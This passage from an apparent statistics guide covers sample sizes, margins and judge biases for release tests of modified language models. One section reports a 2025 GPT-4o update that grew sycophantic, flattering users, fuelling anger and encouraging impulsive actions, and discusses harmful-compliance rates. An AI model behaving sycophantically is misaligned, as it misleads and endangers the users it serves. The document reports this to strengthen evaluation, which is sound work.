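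An easier guide is the record of past releases. Suppose the developer's last six updates scored between 48 and 54% against their predecessors without drawing complaints, and an earlier one that scored 45% had to be withdrawn. A floor of 47% would then be reasonable. However, a lack of complaints doesn't prove that users were satisfied, because unhappy users may have left or had no alternative.

Versions that a developer considers equally good can differ by more than 3 pp. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports Arena ratings of 1,097 and 1,059 for two variants of the model Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release on internal measures. The 38-point gap corresponds to a score of about 55% for the higher-rated variant against the other. This figure is rough because the ratings were uncertain by 18 to 29 points in either direction.

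Past scores are comparable only if they come from similar prompts. Lee warns that differences measured on curated questions may not carry over to open-ended use. With 50 judgements per pair of models, the median difference was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench, a curated set, and 3.9 on Chatbot Arena.

The developer should also compare the baseline with itself, which should give 50%. In the Arena experiment, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, a gap that corresponds to 52.4% against 47.6%. Chance easily explains the gap, since each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way, but a test this imprecise can't support a 3 pp margin. As with accuracy, the remedy is to collect more comparisons and keep the floor unchanged.

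If a large self-comparison gives a score well away from 50%, something in the procedure favours one side. For example, the page may always show the baseline on the left. But a score of 50% doesn't rule out every bias. This check can't reveal a judge's preference for long answers, because two copies of a model write answers of similar length and style.

The preference margin can also be chosen to preserve a share of the baseline's advantage. Suppose the smaller 16-bit model that fits in the same memory scores 38% against the original, 12 pp below parity at 50%. With a 3 pp margin, a modified model at the limit would still keep 9 of those 12 points, or three-quarters of the original's advantage, the same share as for accuracy. This calculation and the record of past releases together support the 47% floor in the invented plan.

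### Ratings on a scale

Some researchers ask people to rate each result and set the margin in points on the rating scale. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, compared two models that adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to conversational requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated both models' results for 30 requests from 1 to 5, without knowing which model produced which. A small specialised model averaged 3.04, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini averaged 2.92. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, was within the equivalence margin of 0.25.

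Stylianou and colleagues defend this margin by comparing it with half the standard deviation of the ratings, a common rule of thumb that would have given a margin of 0.44. Like other noise-based margins, a margin set by this rule widens as raters become less consistent. It also depends on which standard deviation the researcher uses. The paper's figure of 0.88 appears to be the standard deviation after adjusting for harsh raters and difficult requests. The raw ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1, which would have given a margin of 0.55.

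Their results can be used to compare the two kinds of margin. The published win rates imply that listeners rated the two results equally in half of the 330 trials, and that the small model's preference score was 52.9%. A difference of 0.115 scale points therefore corresponded to a preference score 2.9 percentage points above 50%. If the relationship is proportional, a margin of 0.25 scale points corresponds to about 6 percentage points, or a floor of 44% for the preference score.

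*CrownGen* (Bae, Son and colleagues, 2025) set its margin as a share of the rating scale. In 26 cases, two dentists rated dental crown designs that an AI system had drafted and a technician had finished, along with designs made entirely by technicians. The scale ran from 1 to 3, and the margin, fixed in advance, was 0.10 points, or 5% of the range. Bae and colleagues chose it to be stricter than the 10 to 15 percentage points that trials of dental restorations commonly allow. The AI-assisted designs passed, averaging 2.94 against 2.93 for the manual ones.

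A margin of 5% is less strict than it sounds, because about 95% of the ratings were already at the top mark. If the average fell by 0.10 because some designs dropped from 3 to 2, the share of designs needing correction would rise from about 6% to 16%. When nearly everything gets full marks, the scale also can't separate good work from excellent work. On one of the four criteria, the two methods' scores were identical in all 26 cases.

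Side-by-side judgements suit a quantized build better, because judges who see both answers at once can spot small differences. Bae and colleagues kept the two designs for each case 14 days apart, which prevents memory from influencing the ratings but makes small differences harder to see. But a preference score counts a slightly clumsy answer and a useless one equally, as one loss each. If judges also rated a sample of the answers on a scale, their ratings would show how bad the losses are and whether both models are doing badly.

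### Biases that move the score

Some judges favour whichever answer they see first. If the build's answer always comes second, the order alone lowers its score. The usual fix for human judges is to randomise the order. An AI judge can see every pair twice, once in each order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a procedure that does this and also labels the options with random letters, in case the model favours one letter.

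Judging each pair in both orders cancels the position bias but makes the test less sensitive. Suppose a judge decides 40% of pairs by position alone. Each of those pairs yields one win and one loss, so they score 50%, and a 5 pp loss on the other 60% of pairs appears as a 3 pp loss overall. An unreliable judge therefore makes it easier for a worse build to pass. The developer should report how often the verdict changes with the order and replace the judge if this is common.

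Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may be padded or may really be more helpful. Sander and colleagues largely avoided the problem by instructing the model to write 50 to 150 words of plain prose. The watermarked answers averaged 150 tokens and the others 147, so length can't explain much of the result. (The reasoning that the model wrote before answering was 16% longer with the watermark, a cost in time that a comparison of finished answers doesn't capture.)

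When a product has no such length limit, the developer can calculate the score separately for pairs whose answers are similar in length. If the build reaches 50% overall but only 45% in those pairs, its longer answers are probably offsetting a loss in the overall score. The developer then has to find out whether users want the extra length.

An AI judge may also favor qualities that users don't. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs per language. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.63 to 0.66. When neither the judge nor the person called a tie, they chose the same winner 88 to 93% of the time.

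The paper concludes that the judge is a reliable proxy for people, but that alone doesn't justify using it with a 3 pp margin. If the judge picks the wrong winner at random in 7 to 12% of the pairs that aren't ties, a true loss of 3 pp appears as 2.3 to 2.6 pp. If the errors all favour one model and half of the pairs are tied, errors in 10% of the rest would shift the score by 5 pp. Agreement rates don't show whether the errors favour one model, so the developer should have people judge a random sample of the same pairs and compare their preference score with the judge's.

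A judge model's bias toward its own model family should have little effect on a comparison between a quantized model and its original, because both belong to the same family. Fine-tuning carries more risk because it can fit a model to a particular test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its performance on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, by an estimated 112% in relative terms, with limited benefit on other tasks. The judge and prompts for the final test should therefore not be used in training.

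Human judges are also imperfect. In the watermark test, all three judges chose the same option for 54% of the English pairs but only 17% of the Japanese ones. Sander and colleagues call the agreement high because at least two of the three agreed in 88% of cases, but if all three had chosen at random from the four options, at least two would still have agreed about 62% of the time. Random votes pull the score towards 50%, so careless judges make a bad build more likely to pass. To guard against this, the invented plan includes a smaller model as a control, which must score clearly below 47%.

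### Why a preference gain cannot pay for a safety loss

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that evaluations before release "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

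Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and now calls that decision wrong. OpenAI did not publish a preference score, but the update would very probably have passed a floor of 47%.

OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for the update. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If a developer trains a model to win users' approval, their approval in a later test is weak evidence that the model is good for them.

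A loss of user preference should be able to block a release, but a gain should never excuse a failure on another measure. Suppose a developer adds up the outcomes, giving one point for each percentage point of preference gained and subtracting three for each percentage point of added harmful compliance. A build that gains 6 pp in preference and adds 1.5 pp of harmful compliance scores a net 1.5 points, although it breaks the 1 pp limit on harm. Users may even prefer it because of the extra compliance. In the invented plan, a build fails if its preference score is below the floor, earns no credit for scoring above 50%, and must meet the other margins regardless.

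The drawback of this rule is that it will sometimes reject a build that users like much better and that is only slightly less safe. But the harm margin is already the most added harm the developer will accept, and the people harmed are often not the ones who voted.

The preference prompts should leave out harmful requests, because a judge who favours compliance would count a proper refusal as a loss. The developer should also check any unexpected gain, since compressing a model gives users no obvious reason to like it more. If the 4-bit build scored 56%, for example, the developer should read a sample of its winning answers before releasing it.

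## Using a pilot run to set the sample size and reconsider the margins

After choosing the three margins, the developer has to decide how many items each test needs. That number depends mostly on how often the two models get different results, which a pilot run of a few hundred items can estimate. The pilot may also show that a margin is too small to test with the items available, in which case the developer must decide whether to change it.

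### The sample-size formula

Each benchmark item scores 1 if only the baseline gets it right, −1 if only the modified model does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the observed loss. If the true loss is d and the discordance rate is p_d, each score has variance p_d − d², so the standard error of the observed loss over n items is √((p_d − d²)/n).

The build passes if the observed loss plus z_α standard errors is below the margin m. To pass with probability 1 − β, it needs a gap between d and m of at least z_α + z_β standard errors. Solving for n gives

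$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,(p_d - d^2)}{(m-d)^2}$$

For a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power, z_α is 1.645, z_β is 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18.

Suppose the original and the 4-bit build in the invented example get different results on 36 of 300 pilot items, a discordance rate of 12%.

| Assumed true loss | Items for a 1 pp margin | Items for a 2 pp margin | Items for a 3 pp margin |
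|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,420 | 1,855 | 825 |
| 0.5 pp | 29,671 | 3,297 | 1,187 |
| 1 pp | no number is enough | 7,413 | 1,854 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed, and so does a true loss of half the margin. With 1,855 items and a 2 pp margin, a build that loses 1 pp would pass only about a third of the time, even though the developer has agreed to accept that loss. Quantization usually causes some loss, so planning for 0.5 pp is safer than planning for none. Lowering the error rate to 2.5% would add 27% to every figure in the table.

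*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives sample sizes for comparing prediction models, and these also depend on both the margin and the expected difference. It warns that "smaller expected differences" need more data. The difference there is the new model's advantage over the old one, so a new model that is expected to do worse needs more data, as in the table.

The formula can also be solved for the margin. If the true loss is zero, the smallest margin that n items can test with 80% power is 2.49 × √(p_d/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for the smallest detectable difference between two ways of choosing video frames for a model. The two methods got different results on 35 of 200 questions, so the study could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 pp or more. This limit depends on both the number of questions and how often the methods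 disagree, and it would be lower for two methods that disagreed less often.

For harmful compliance, suppose the discordance rate is 5%. A 1 pp margin then needs 3,092 prompts if quantization causes no true rise.

A preference judgement scores 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the models are equally good and a share t of the comparisons are ties, each score has variance (1 − t)/4, which replaces p_d − d². With a 3 pp margin, the test needs about 1,200 comparisons if 30% are ties. It would need about 360 if 79% were ties, as in the watermark study by Sander and colleagues.

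### How much a pilot of 300 can tell

Suppose the pilot has 300 items for each test. The last column shows how the required sample size varies over the 95% interval for the pilot's rate.

| Test | Pilot result | 95% interval for the rate | Size needed | Range of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2 pp | 36 discordant pairs (12%) | 8.8 to 16.2% | 1,855 | 1,360 to 2,500 |
| Harmful compliance, 1 pp | 15 discordant pairs (5%) | 3.1 to 8.1% | 3,092 | 1,890 to 5,000 |
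| Preference, 3 pp | 90 ties (30%) | 25.1 to 35.4% | 1,203 | 1,110 to 1,290 |

The pilot gives a fairly good estimate of the sample size needed for the preference test, but the size needed for the harm test remains uncertain by a factor of more than two. If the true discordance rate for accuracy were 16.2%, a test with 1,855 items would have 69% power instead of 80%. Planning for a rate somewhat above the estimate is a reasonable precaution. For accuracy, the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval is 13.7%, which requires about 2,100 items.

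*Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of bias in clinical AI agents, shows how much a small pilot can mislead. It estimated how many patient cases would produce 25 discordant pairs. Four cases run repeatedly gave a discordance rate of 13.6%, which implied that 184 cases were needed, while sixteen cases gave a rate of 8.7%, which implied 289. A lower rate means more cases are needed here because the target is a number of discordant pairs, but in a test against a margin it means fewer are needed. The audit left out an earlier pilot, which had implied only 120 cases, because it had used a reworded prompt on one side of the comparison. A pilot needs the same prompts, graders and serving set-up as the final run.

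A pilot of this size is too small to estimate the true loss, d, reliably. With 36 discordant pairs in 300 items, the standard error of the estimated loss is 2 pp, as large as the margin. The developer therefore has to assume a value for d, based on either experience with similar builds or the largest acceptable loss at which they still want the modified model to pass the test.

The build also has to pass all three tests. In *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022) deal with the same problem for medical tests, which have to be accurate for both sick and healthy people. They multiply the power of the separate tests to get the overall power. With three independent tests at 80% power each, a harmless build has a 51% chance of passing all of them. To raise that chance to 80%, each test needs about 93% power and 56% more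 items, which brings the harm test to 4,831 prompts.

Stark and colleagues divide the power unevenly between the two tests to reduce the total number of patients. An uneven split also helps when harmful prompts are scarce. If the accuracy and preference tests have 97% power, the harm test needs only 85%, which takes about 3,600 prompts. The accuracy test then needs more benchmark items, about 3,730, and the preference test needs more comparisons, about 2,420.

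### Discordance rates in 1,707 public comparisons

Before running a pilot, a developer can look up typical rates in Singh's atlas of 1,707 public comparisons. The sample sizes below are for a margin of 2 percentage points and assume no true loss.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Median discordance rate | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 24 | 3.4% | 519 |
| BBH | 192 | 4.4% | 681 |
| HellaSwag | 23 | 4.5% | 695 |
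| GPQA | 24 | 4.8% | 749 |
| IFEval | 8 | 5.2% | 800 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 5.3% | 827 |
| GSM8K | 24 | 7.7% | 1,184 |
| ARC-Challenge | 17 | 7.9% | 1,218 |
| WinoGrande | 23 | 9.2% | 1,416 |
| MMLU | 1,311 | 14.0% | 2,164 |
| MATH | 56 | 14.1% | 2,186 |
| All | 1,707 | 12.0% | 1,855 |

An analysis that ignored the pairing would need 7,722 items for the combined rate, about four times as many as a paired analysis. Pairing reduces the number of items needed by a factor that ranges from 2.3 on GSM8K to 14.7 on MuSR, where the two models seldom disagree.

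GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder than MMLU. The original models typically scored 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU. But MMLU needs almost three times as many items because its discordance rate is almost three times as high. Singh correctly concludes that difficulty doesn't determine the sample size. The formula contains the discordance rate but not the score.

But the atlas can't show that MMLU itself causes more disagreement than GPQA, because all its MMLU comparisons use the older, mostly volunteer-made builds and all its GPQA comparisons use the newer builds from one vendor. This follows from the counts, since the comparisons on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande add up to exactly the 1,398 older ones, and those on the other six benchmarks to the 309 newer ones. Gentler compression in the newer builds could therefore explain much of the gap. The benchmark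 clearly matters too, since the newer builds have a disagreement rate of 14.1% on MATH and only 4.8% on GPQA, probably because MATH requires long written solutions, in which one early change can alter the final answer.

The combined rate of 12% has the same weakness, because 82% of the comparisons are older ones. The median for the newer builds is 4.8%, and at that rate the test would need 742 items instead of 1,855. Rates also vary widely within a single benchmark. For the middle half of the GSM8K comparisons, the required number of items ranges from 619 to 3,068. On MMLU-Pro, where the atlas has a median of 5.3%, Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit build changed 2,472 of 12,032 results, or 20.5%. At that rate the test would need about 3,200 items instead of 827. The atlas is useful for a first budget, but it does not replace a pilot on the developer's own two models.

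A benchmark can have too few questions even when the required sample is small. GPQA's largest version has 546 questions, fewer than the 749 a typical comparison needs.

Singh's sample sizes are also too small for their stated purpose, an equivalence test with 80% power. The formula gives 80% power for a one-sided non-inferiority test. If there is no true difference, each of the two one-sided tests in an equivalence test fails 20% of the time. The two never fail together at these sizes, so the equivalence test fails about 40% of the time and has about 60% power. Using 1.282 instead of 0.842 in the formula gives the equivalence test 80% power and raises every size by 39%, so the combined figure becomes 2,570.

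The sizes are right for the 4-bit build, which only has to be non-inferior. In Singh's audit of published claims, the correction matters only for the GPTQ paper, whose 1,838 items had been enough at the lower quartile of comparable discordance rates. With the correction, even that rate requires about 1,890 items. Before publication, Singh had caught a related error in the project's code, which used a two-sided value for z_α and would have raised every size by about 27%.

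### When the margin is too small to test

The harm test is the most likely to need an impractically large sample. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had 889 held-out harmful requests. At a discordance rate of 5%, that is enough to test a margin of about 1.9 pp, but not 1 pp. The rate may well be higher. Two runs of their unmodified DeepSeek-V2-Lite got different labels on 36 of 472 requests, or 7.6%. In Kaya's main test, 4-bit builds changed the label on 8 to 18.5% of requests. At a rate of 18%, testing a 1 pp margin would take more than 11,000 prompts.

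Researchers disagree about whether the variance found in a pilot should change the margin. One view is that it should affect only the sample size, because the margin is the amount of loss that is tolerable, and a noisy test doesn't make a larger loss tolerable. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, apply this view strictly. Their plan for comparing the languages in which models read and reason sets a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points and uses a separate pilot to estimate the discordance rate. If the required sample exceeds their resource limit, they keep data collection on hold and don't change the margin.

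The opposing view is that a margin is useless if no feasible test can resolve it, so researchers should reconsider it openly. Singh allows a developer with too few items to widen the margin, provided they report the one they used. *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*, a paper by trial statisticians, goes further and recommends against keeping the margin fixed by default when the event rate in the control group differs from what researchers expected.

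*Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) uses as its main example OVIVA, a trial of oral against intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of the control group and set a margin of 5 percentage points. At an interim analysis, treatment had failed in 12.5% of all patients, and this higher rate cut the trial's power from 90% to below 60%. The investigators raised the margin to 7.5 points, and three oversight committees agreed.

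Their stated reason was clinical. If treatment fails in one patient in eight anyway, doctors may accept a somewhat larger increase in failures in return for sparing patients weeks on a drip. The change also restored some of the lost power.

*Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* gives a rule for such a change that researchers can write down in advance. If the observed control rate differs from the expected one by more than a set amount, a formula gives a new margin that keeps the test's power roughly constant. For the 4-bit build, suppose the developer expected the original to have a harmful compliance rate of 0.5%, but the pilot showed 3%. The formula would widen the margin from 1 pp to about 2 pp.

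For harmful compliance, that change would be a mistake. An extra harmful answer does the same damage however many the original model gives, so a higher baseline rate is no reason to accept more of them. The formula widens the margin because higher rates are noisier, so the margin is still based on noise.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because a margin depends on factual assumptions as well as values, and a pilot can correct those assumptions. *Exploring different objectives in non-inferiority trials* makes this point about treatments that could replace a standard one because they have other benefits. The margin then depends on how large those benefits are. If the trial measures them, it is logical to revise the margin before the final analysis, as long as whoever revises it can't see the main outcome.

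The accuracy margin for the 4-bit build depends in the same way on a saving of $2.50 per 1,000 answers, which made the break-even loss 2.5 pp. If the pilot showed a saving of only $1.80, the break-even loss would be 1.8 pp, and a 2 pp margin would allow a build whose extra errors cost more than it saves. Keeping the margin at four-fifths of the break-even loss would reduce the margin to about 1.4 pp and almost double the number of items needed. Using a pilot to revise margins is justified only if the developer also accepts revisions that make the test harder.

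Before widening a margin, the developer can check whether they would have accepted the wider one if test items were free. In the example, the accuracy margin could rise to at most 2.5 pp on that basis, but nothing supports a wider harm margin.

Suppose the developer can find only 2,000 suitable harmful prompts instead of 3,092. These are the main choices:

| Choice | Result at a true rise of zero | Drawback |
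|---|---|---|
| Write 1,092 more prompts | 80% power at 1 pp | Takes time, and close paraphrases add little information |
| Reduce discordance to 3%, for example with a more consistent grader | 83% power at 1 pp | May not be achievable |
| Run the test with 2,000 prompts | 64% power at 1 pp | A harmless build fails more than a third of the time |
| Widen the margin to 1.25 pp | 80% power at 1.25 pp | Would let a 0.5% baseline rate rise to 1.75% |
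| Make no claim of non-inferiority | An interval for the rise | The build does not pass |

Running an underpowered test can be defensible because the chance of passing a build at or beyond the margin is still no more than 5%. Low power makes an acceptable build more likely to fail, which hurts the developer rather than users. The 5% limit holds only for a single run, so repeating the test with new prompts until the build passes removes this protection.

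A better benchmark can also lower the discordance rate if it removes irrelevant disagreement, such as the grader scoring similar answers differently. Choosing items on which the models rarely differ would lower the rate too, but it could hide a real loss.

*Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing language models for unfair treatment of different groups, combines two of these choices. It raised the number of paired prompts about refusals from 30 to 50, because 30 could reveal only flagrant bias. At a discordance rate of 30%, 50 pairs yield only 15 discordant ones, and about 84% of those would have to favour the same group for the test to detect bias reliably. For any subset with fewer than 25 pairs, the analysis software reports an interval and the words "insufficient sample" but runs no test, and because this rule is in the code, no one can make an exception for a welcome result.

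### Revising the plan without seeing the result

The developer needs b + c, the number of discordant pairs, to set the sample size. They should avoid looking at b − c, which shows which model did better and isn't needed for this. A script can print the total and hide everything else. The total gives almost no information about which model did better. If the models are equally good, 36 discordant pairs are just as likely to split 20 to 16 as 16 to 20. A very small total is an exception because it limits how large the observed loss can be. With three discordant pairs in 300, the loss can't be more than 1 pp.

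Trial statisticians call this blinded sample-size re-estimation. In simulations by Stark and colleagues, it did not raise the rate of false passes. Looking at the direction of the difference is riskier. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns that, without a suitable method, changing the sample size after seeing the treatment's effect can double the error rate. It also notes that re-estimated sizes go up more often than down and may be unaffordable.

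The pilot's discordance rate also needs checking against the assumptions behind the sample size calculation. In *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017) planned a comparison of two ways to diagnose pancreatic cancer. They needed between 186 and 598 patients to compare how well each method detected the disease, depending on how often the methods agreed. After 187 patients, putting the raw agreement rate into their formula gave a sample size of 242. But a slightly higher rate would have given −22, because it would have contradicted the accuracies they had assumed. They recommend estimating the rate within the limits those assumptions allow. For a quantized build, the corresponding limit is that the discordance rate can't be smaller than the assumed loss.

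Many trials keep the pilot patients in the final analysis, a design known as an internal pilot. Discarding these patients would waste their time and a lot of money. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* traces the approach to Wittes and Brittain in 1990. Keeping the pilot patients can increase the error rate only slightly. In *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials*, it rose from 5% to at most 5.64% without any correction, and often no correction was necessary.

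Benchmark items are much easier to obtain, so the invented plan leaves the pilot items out of the final test. Developers also use a pilot to repair prompts, answer extraction and graders, and those repairs may work better on the pilot items than on new items. Harmful prompts are scarce, so keeping the pilot ones in the final test is defensible if the plan allows it beforehand and nobody has looked at b − c or used those prompts for repairs.

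If the final test leaves out the pilot items, its error rate is correct for any margin set before the test, even if the developer has seen the pilot's losses. Hiding b − c keeps the developer from adjusting the margin to fit those losses. A developer who saw a 3 pp loss in the pilot could otherwise raise the margin to 5 pp. The test would then control the risk of passing a build that loses 5 pp or more, a loss the developer had never meant to accept.

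White and colleagues apply the same principle to trials, where they allow researchers to revise a margin in light of the control group's event rate or the overall rate, but not the estimated treatment effect. They recommend specifying in advance who will decide, when, on what evidence, how large a discrepancy will trigger a change, and how the analysis will control the error rate. In their example, the significance level drops from 2.5% to 0.75% if the margin changes. Even so, the error rate reaches 4.7% in some cases, because the same patients' data determine both the margin and the result. Setting the margin before a final run on new items avoids this problem.

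Because the written plan requires every change to be dated, readers can check what could have influenced each one. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which tested whether models reject mechanical designs that would fail, reports its 260 pilot trials separately and leaves them out of the main analysis. An amendment fixed the main set of tests at 00:16 UTC on 11 October. The first pilot result with one of the prompts came at 03:34, so it can't have influenced the amendment.

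### Three late changes

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues set their 3 pp margin and chose their 21 main tests after running two of their seven models. They disclose this and repeat the analysis on the other five. Four changes remain significant, including the rise in harmful compliance on OLMoE. The largest rise, 18.4 pp on Qwen1.5-MoE, is not among them, so that model must have been one of the first two. That rise would exceed any sensible margin, so the timing hardly weakens the finding.

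The timing matters more for their claim that SafeStart is non-inferior. They fixed the analysis for that claim on 28 October 2026, before the test on the 889 new requests, so those results could not have influenced the margin. The verdicts would also be the same for any margin between 2.10 and 4.37 pp. Choosing the margin late therefore did little to weaken the statistical conclusions.

Kaya ran a pilot on 150 prompts before registering the study, then included them among the 562 prompts of the main test. If the pilot results had influenced which effects Kaya looked for, counting those prompts again would have exaggerated the evidence. Kaya therefore repeated the analysis on the other 412 prompts, and the results held for all three models. This is a good remedy when prompts are scarce, although it would have been simpler to leave the pilot prompts out from the start.

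A second check in the same study was too small. Kaya added the 4-bit build's rounding errors to the weights of a 16-bit model, which should have made it behave like the 4-bit build. On 150 prompts, its rise in harmful compliance was 4.0 pp smaller than the 4-bit build's, but the interval ran from 9.3 pp smaller to 1.3 pp larger. Kaya reran the check on all the prompts and found a rise of 4.8 pp, close to the 4-bit build's 6.2 pp. Adding data only after a disappointing result can bias a study, but Kaya lists the change and reports both results, so readers can judge it themselves.

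Singh's change of rule did the most damage, raising the number of claims with too few items from one to five. The audit plan said, ambiguously, that the analysis would also use a claim's own margin "when it states one". No source stated a margin, but Singh treated the largest difference each source reported as its margin. The number of claims with too few items fell to four when Singh excluded a claim that the method couldn't assess. It returned to one when an amendment signed on 31 July 2026 withdrew the rule and restored the 2 pp margin.

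The withdrawn rule treated the reported difference as the largest acceptable loss, which penalised the builds that had done best. A reported difference of 0.15 pp would have required ruling out a loss of 0.15 pp, which takes about 330,000 items at a discordance rate of 12%. A reported difference of 2 pp would have required only 1,855 items. Singh also withdrew the published estimates that the evaluations had 2 to 12.9 times too few items, but kept the superseded files public so that readers can trace the change.

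## Testing pass-or-fail results with McNemar's test and intervals for paired proportions

After the final run, the developer counts b, the items that only the baseline got right, and c, the items that only the modified model got right. McNemar's test uses these counts to check whether there is any loss. To judge whether the loss is within the margin, the developer needs a different calculation that also uses n, the total number of items.

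### How McNemar's exact test works

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the test in 1947 for comparing two percentages measured on the same people. It starts from the assumption that the two models are equally accurate. In that case an item on which they differ is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so each discordant pair is like a coin toss. Given b + c tosses, the number of losses follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. The p-value is the chance of getting b or more losses:

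$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

With ten discordant pairs, for example, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences of losses and gains. At least eight pairs are losses in 56 of them, so a split of 8 losses to 2 gains has a p-value of 5.5% and just misses significance at the 5% level. A split of 9 to 1 has a p-value of 1.1%.

McNemar's original test approximates the p-value by comparing (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution, and it tests for a difference in either direction. Kübler and colleagues recommend a version that computes the binomial sum exactly and tests only for losses. Testing in one direction halves the p-value whenever the modified model did worse, which makes the test more sensitive to damage.

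The formula contains b and c but not n, so the p-value measures only how lopsided the discordant pairs are. It can't be used to check a margin, which limits the net loss as a share of all items. Suppose b is 130 and c is 110. The p-value is 0.11 whether the benchmark has 2,000 items or 200,000, although the observed loss is 1 pp in the first case and 0.01 pp in the second.

### The test against a margin

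The calculation that does use n is an upper confidence bound on the loss. The observed loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error follows from the variance used to plan the sample size, with the observed counts in place of the assumed rates:

$$\text{upper bound} = \frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645\times\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

The multiplier 1.645 sets the one-sided error rate at 5%. The modified model passes if the upper bound is below the margin, m. Here are three invented results for the 4-bit build. For harmful compliance, b is the number of requests that only the 4-bit build answered harmfully, and c is the number that only the original did.

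| Test | n | b | c | Loss or rise | McNemar p-value | Upper bound | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,000 | 130 | 110 | 1.00 pp | 0.11 | 2.27 pp | 2 pp | not shown |
| Accuracy, larger run | 20,000 | 1,050 | 900 | 0.75 pp | 0.0004 | 1.11 pp | 2 pp | passes |
| Harmful compliance | 3,100 | 80 | 75 | 0.16 pp | 0.37 | 0.82 pp | 1 pp | passes |

In the first result, a loss equal to the 2 pp margin would be a net loss of 40 items, splitting the 240 discordant pairs 140 to 100. With no loss, the split would be 120 to 120. The observed split of 130 to 110 is halfway between, so the data fit a 2 pp loss about as well as they fit no loss.

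At the same rates, a run of about 3,250 items would have passed. But the developer can't simply add items now, because the 5% error rate holds only for a single run.

In the larger run, by contrast, McNemar's test leaves almost no doubt that the build is worse, but the margin test shows that the loss is acceptable.

The third result passes despite 80 newly harmful answers, because the margin applies to the net rise and the answers to 75 other requests stopped being harmful. The developer should still read the 80 answers, because the rate doesn't reflect how serious each request is.

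None of the three verdicts depends on the choice of error rate. At 2.5%, the rate drug regulators use, the upper bounds are 2.52, 1.18 and 0.95 percentage points.

A statistically significant difference can still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, though it compares languages rather than model versions. It tested whether models solved logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean. Three kinds of puzzle had matching items in the two languages, 900 pairs in all. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four of the 12 models analysed. The largest difference was 4.8 pp, and one of the four models did better in Korean. All 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 pp in either direction.

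Choi and colleagues describe the four as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent", which is fair only if 10 pp is a sensible margin. They chose it to match the tolerance they allowed when setting puzzle difficulty, rather than basing it on what a Korean user would notice. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model with the 4.8 pp gap, the published p-values imply a 90% interval that reaches almost 8 pp. Choi and colleagues corrected the equivalence tests, but not the McNemar tests, for the number of models. With the same correction, none of the four differences would be significant.

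### Tango's score interval

The simple upper bound works well when there are many discordant pairs. When there are few, it can pass a bad model too often. If chance produces fewer losses than usual, the observed loss and its standard error are both too small, because they come from the same counts.

Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, corrected this with what statisticians call a score test (the name has nothing to do with benchmark scores). Tango's method takes the standard error from what the data would look like if the loss were exactly as large as the margin. It has four steps:

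1. Assume that the true loss equals m. The probability of a loss on any item, x, is then m larger than the probability of a gain.
2. Find the value of x under which the observed counts are most likely. It is the larger solution of

$$2n\,x^2-\big[\,b+c+(2n+b-c)\,m\,\big]\,x+b\,m(1+m)=0$$

3. Use x to work out how far the observed loss is below the margin, in standard errors:

$$Z=\frac{nm-(b-c)}{\sqrt{\,n\,(2x-m-m^2)\,}}$$

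4. Pass the model if Z is above 1.645.

To get an upper bound instead of a yes-or-no result, software repeats these steps with different values of m until Z equals 1.645. The R function documented in *The Tango asymptotic score confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* does this.

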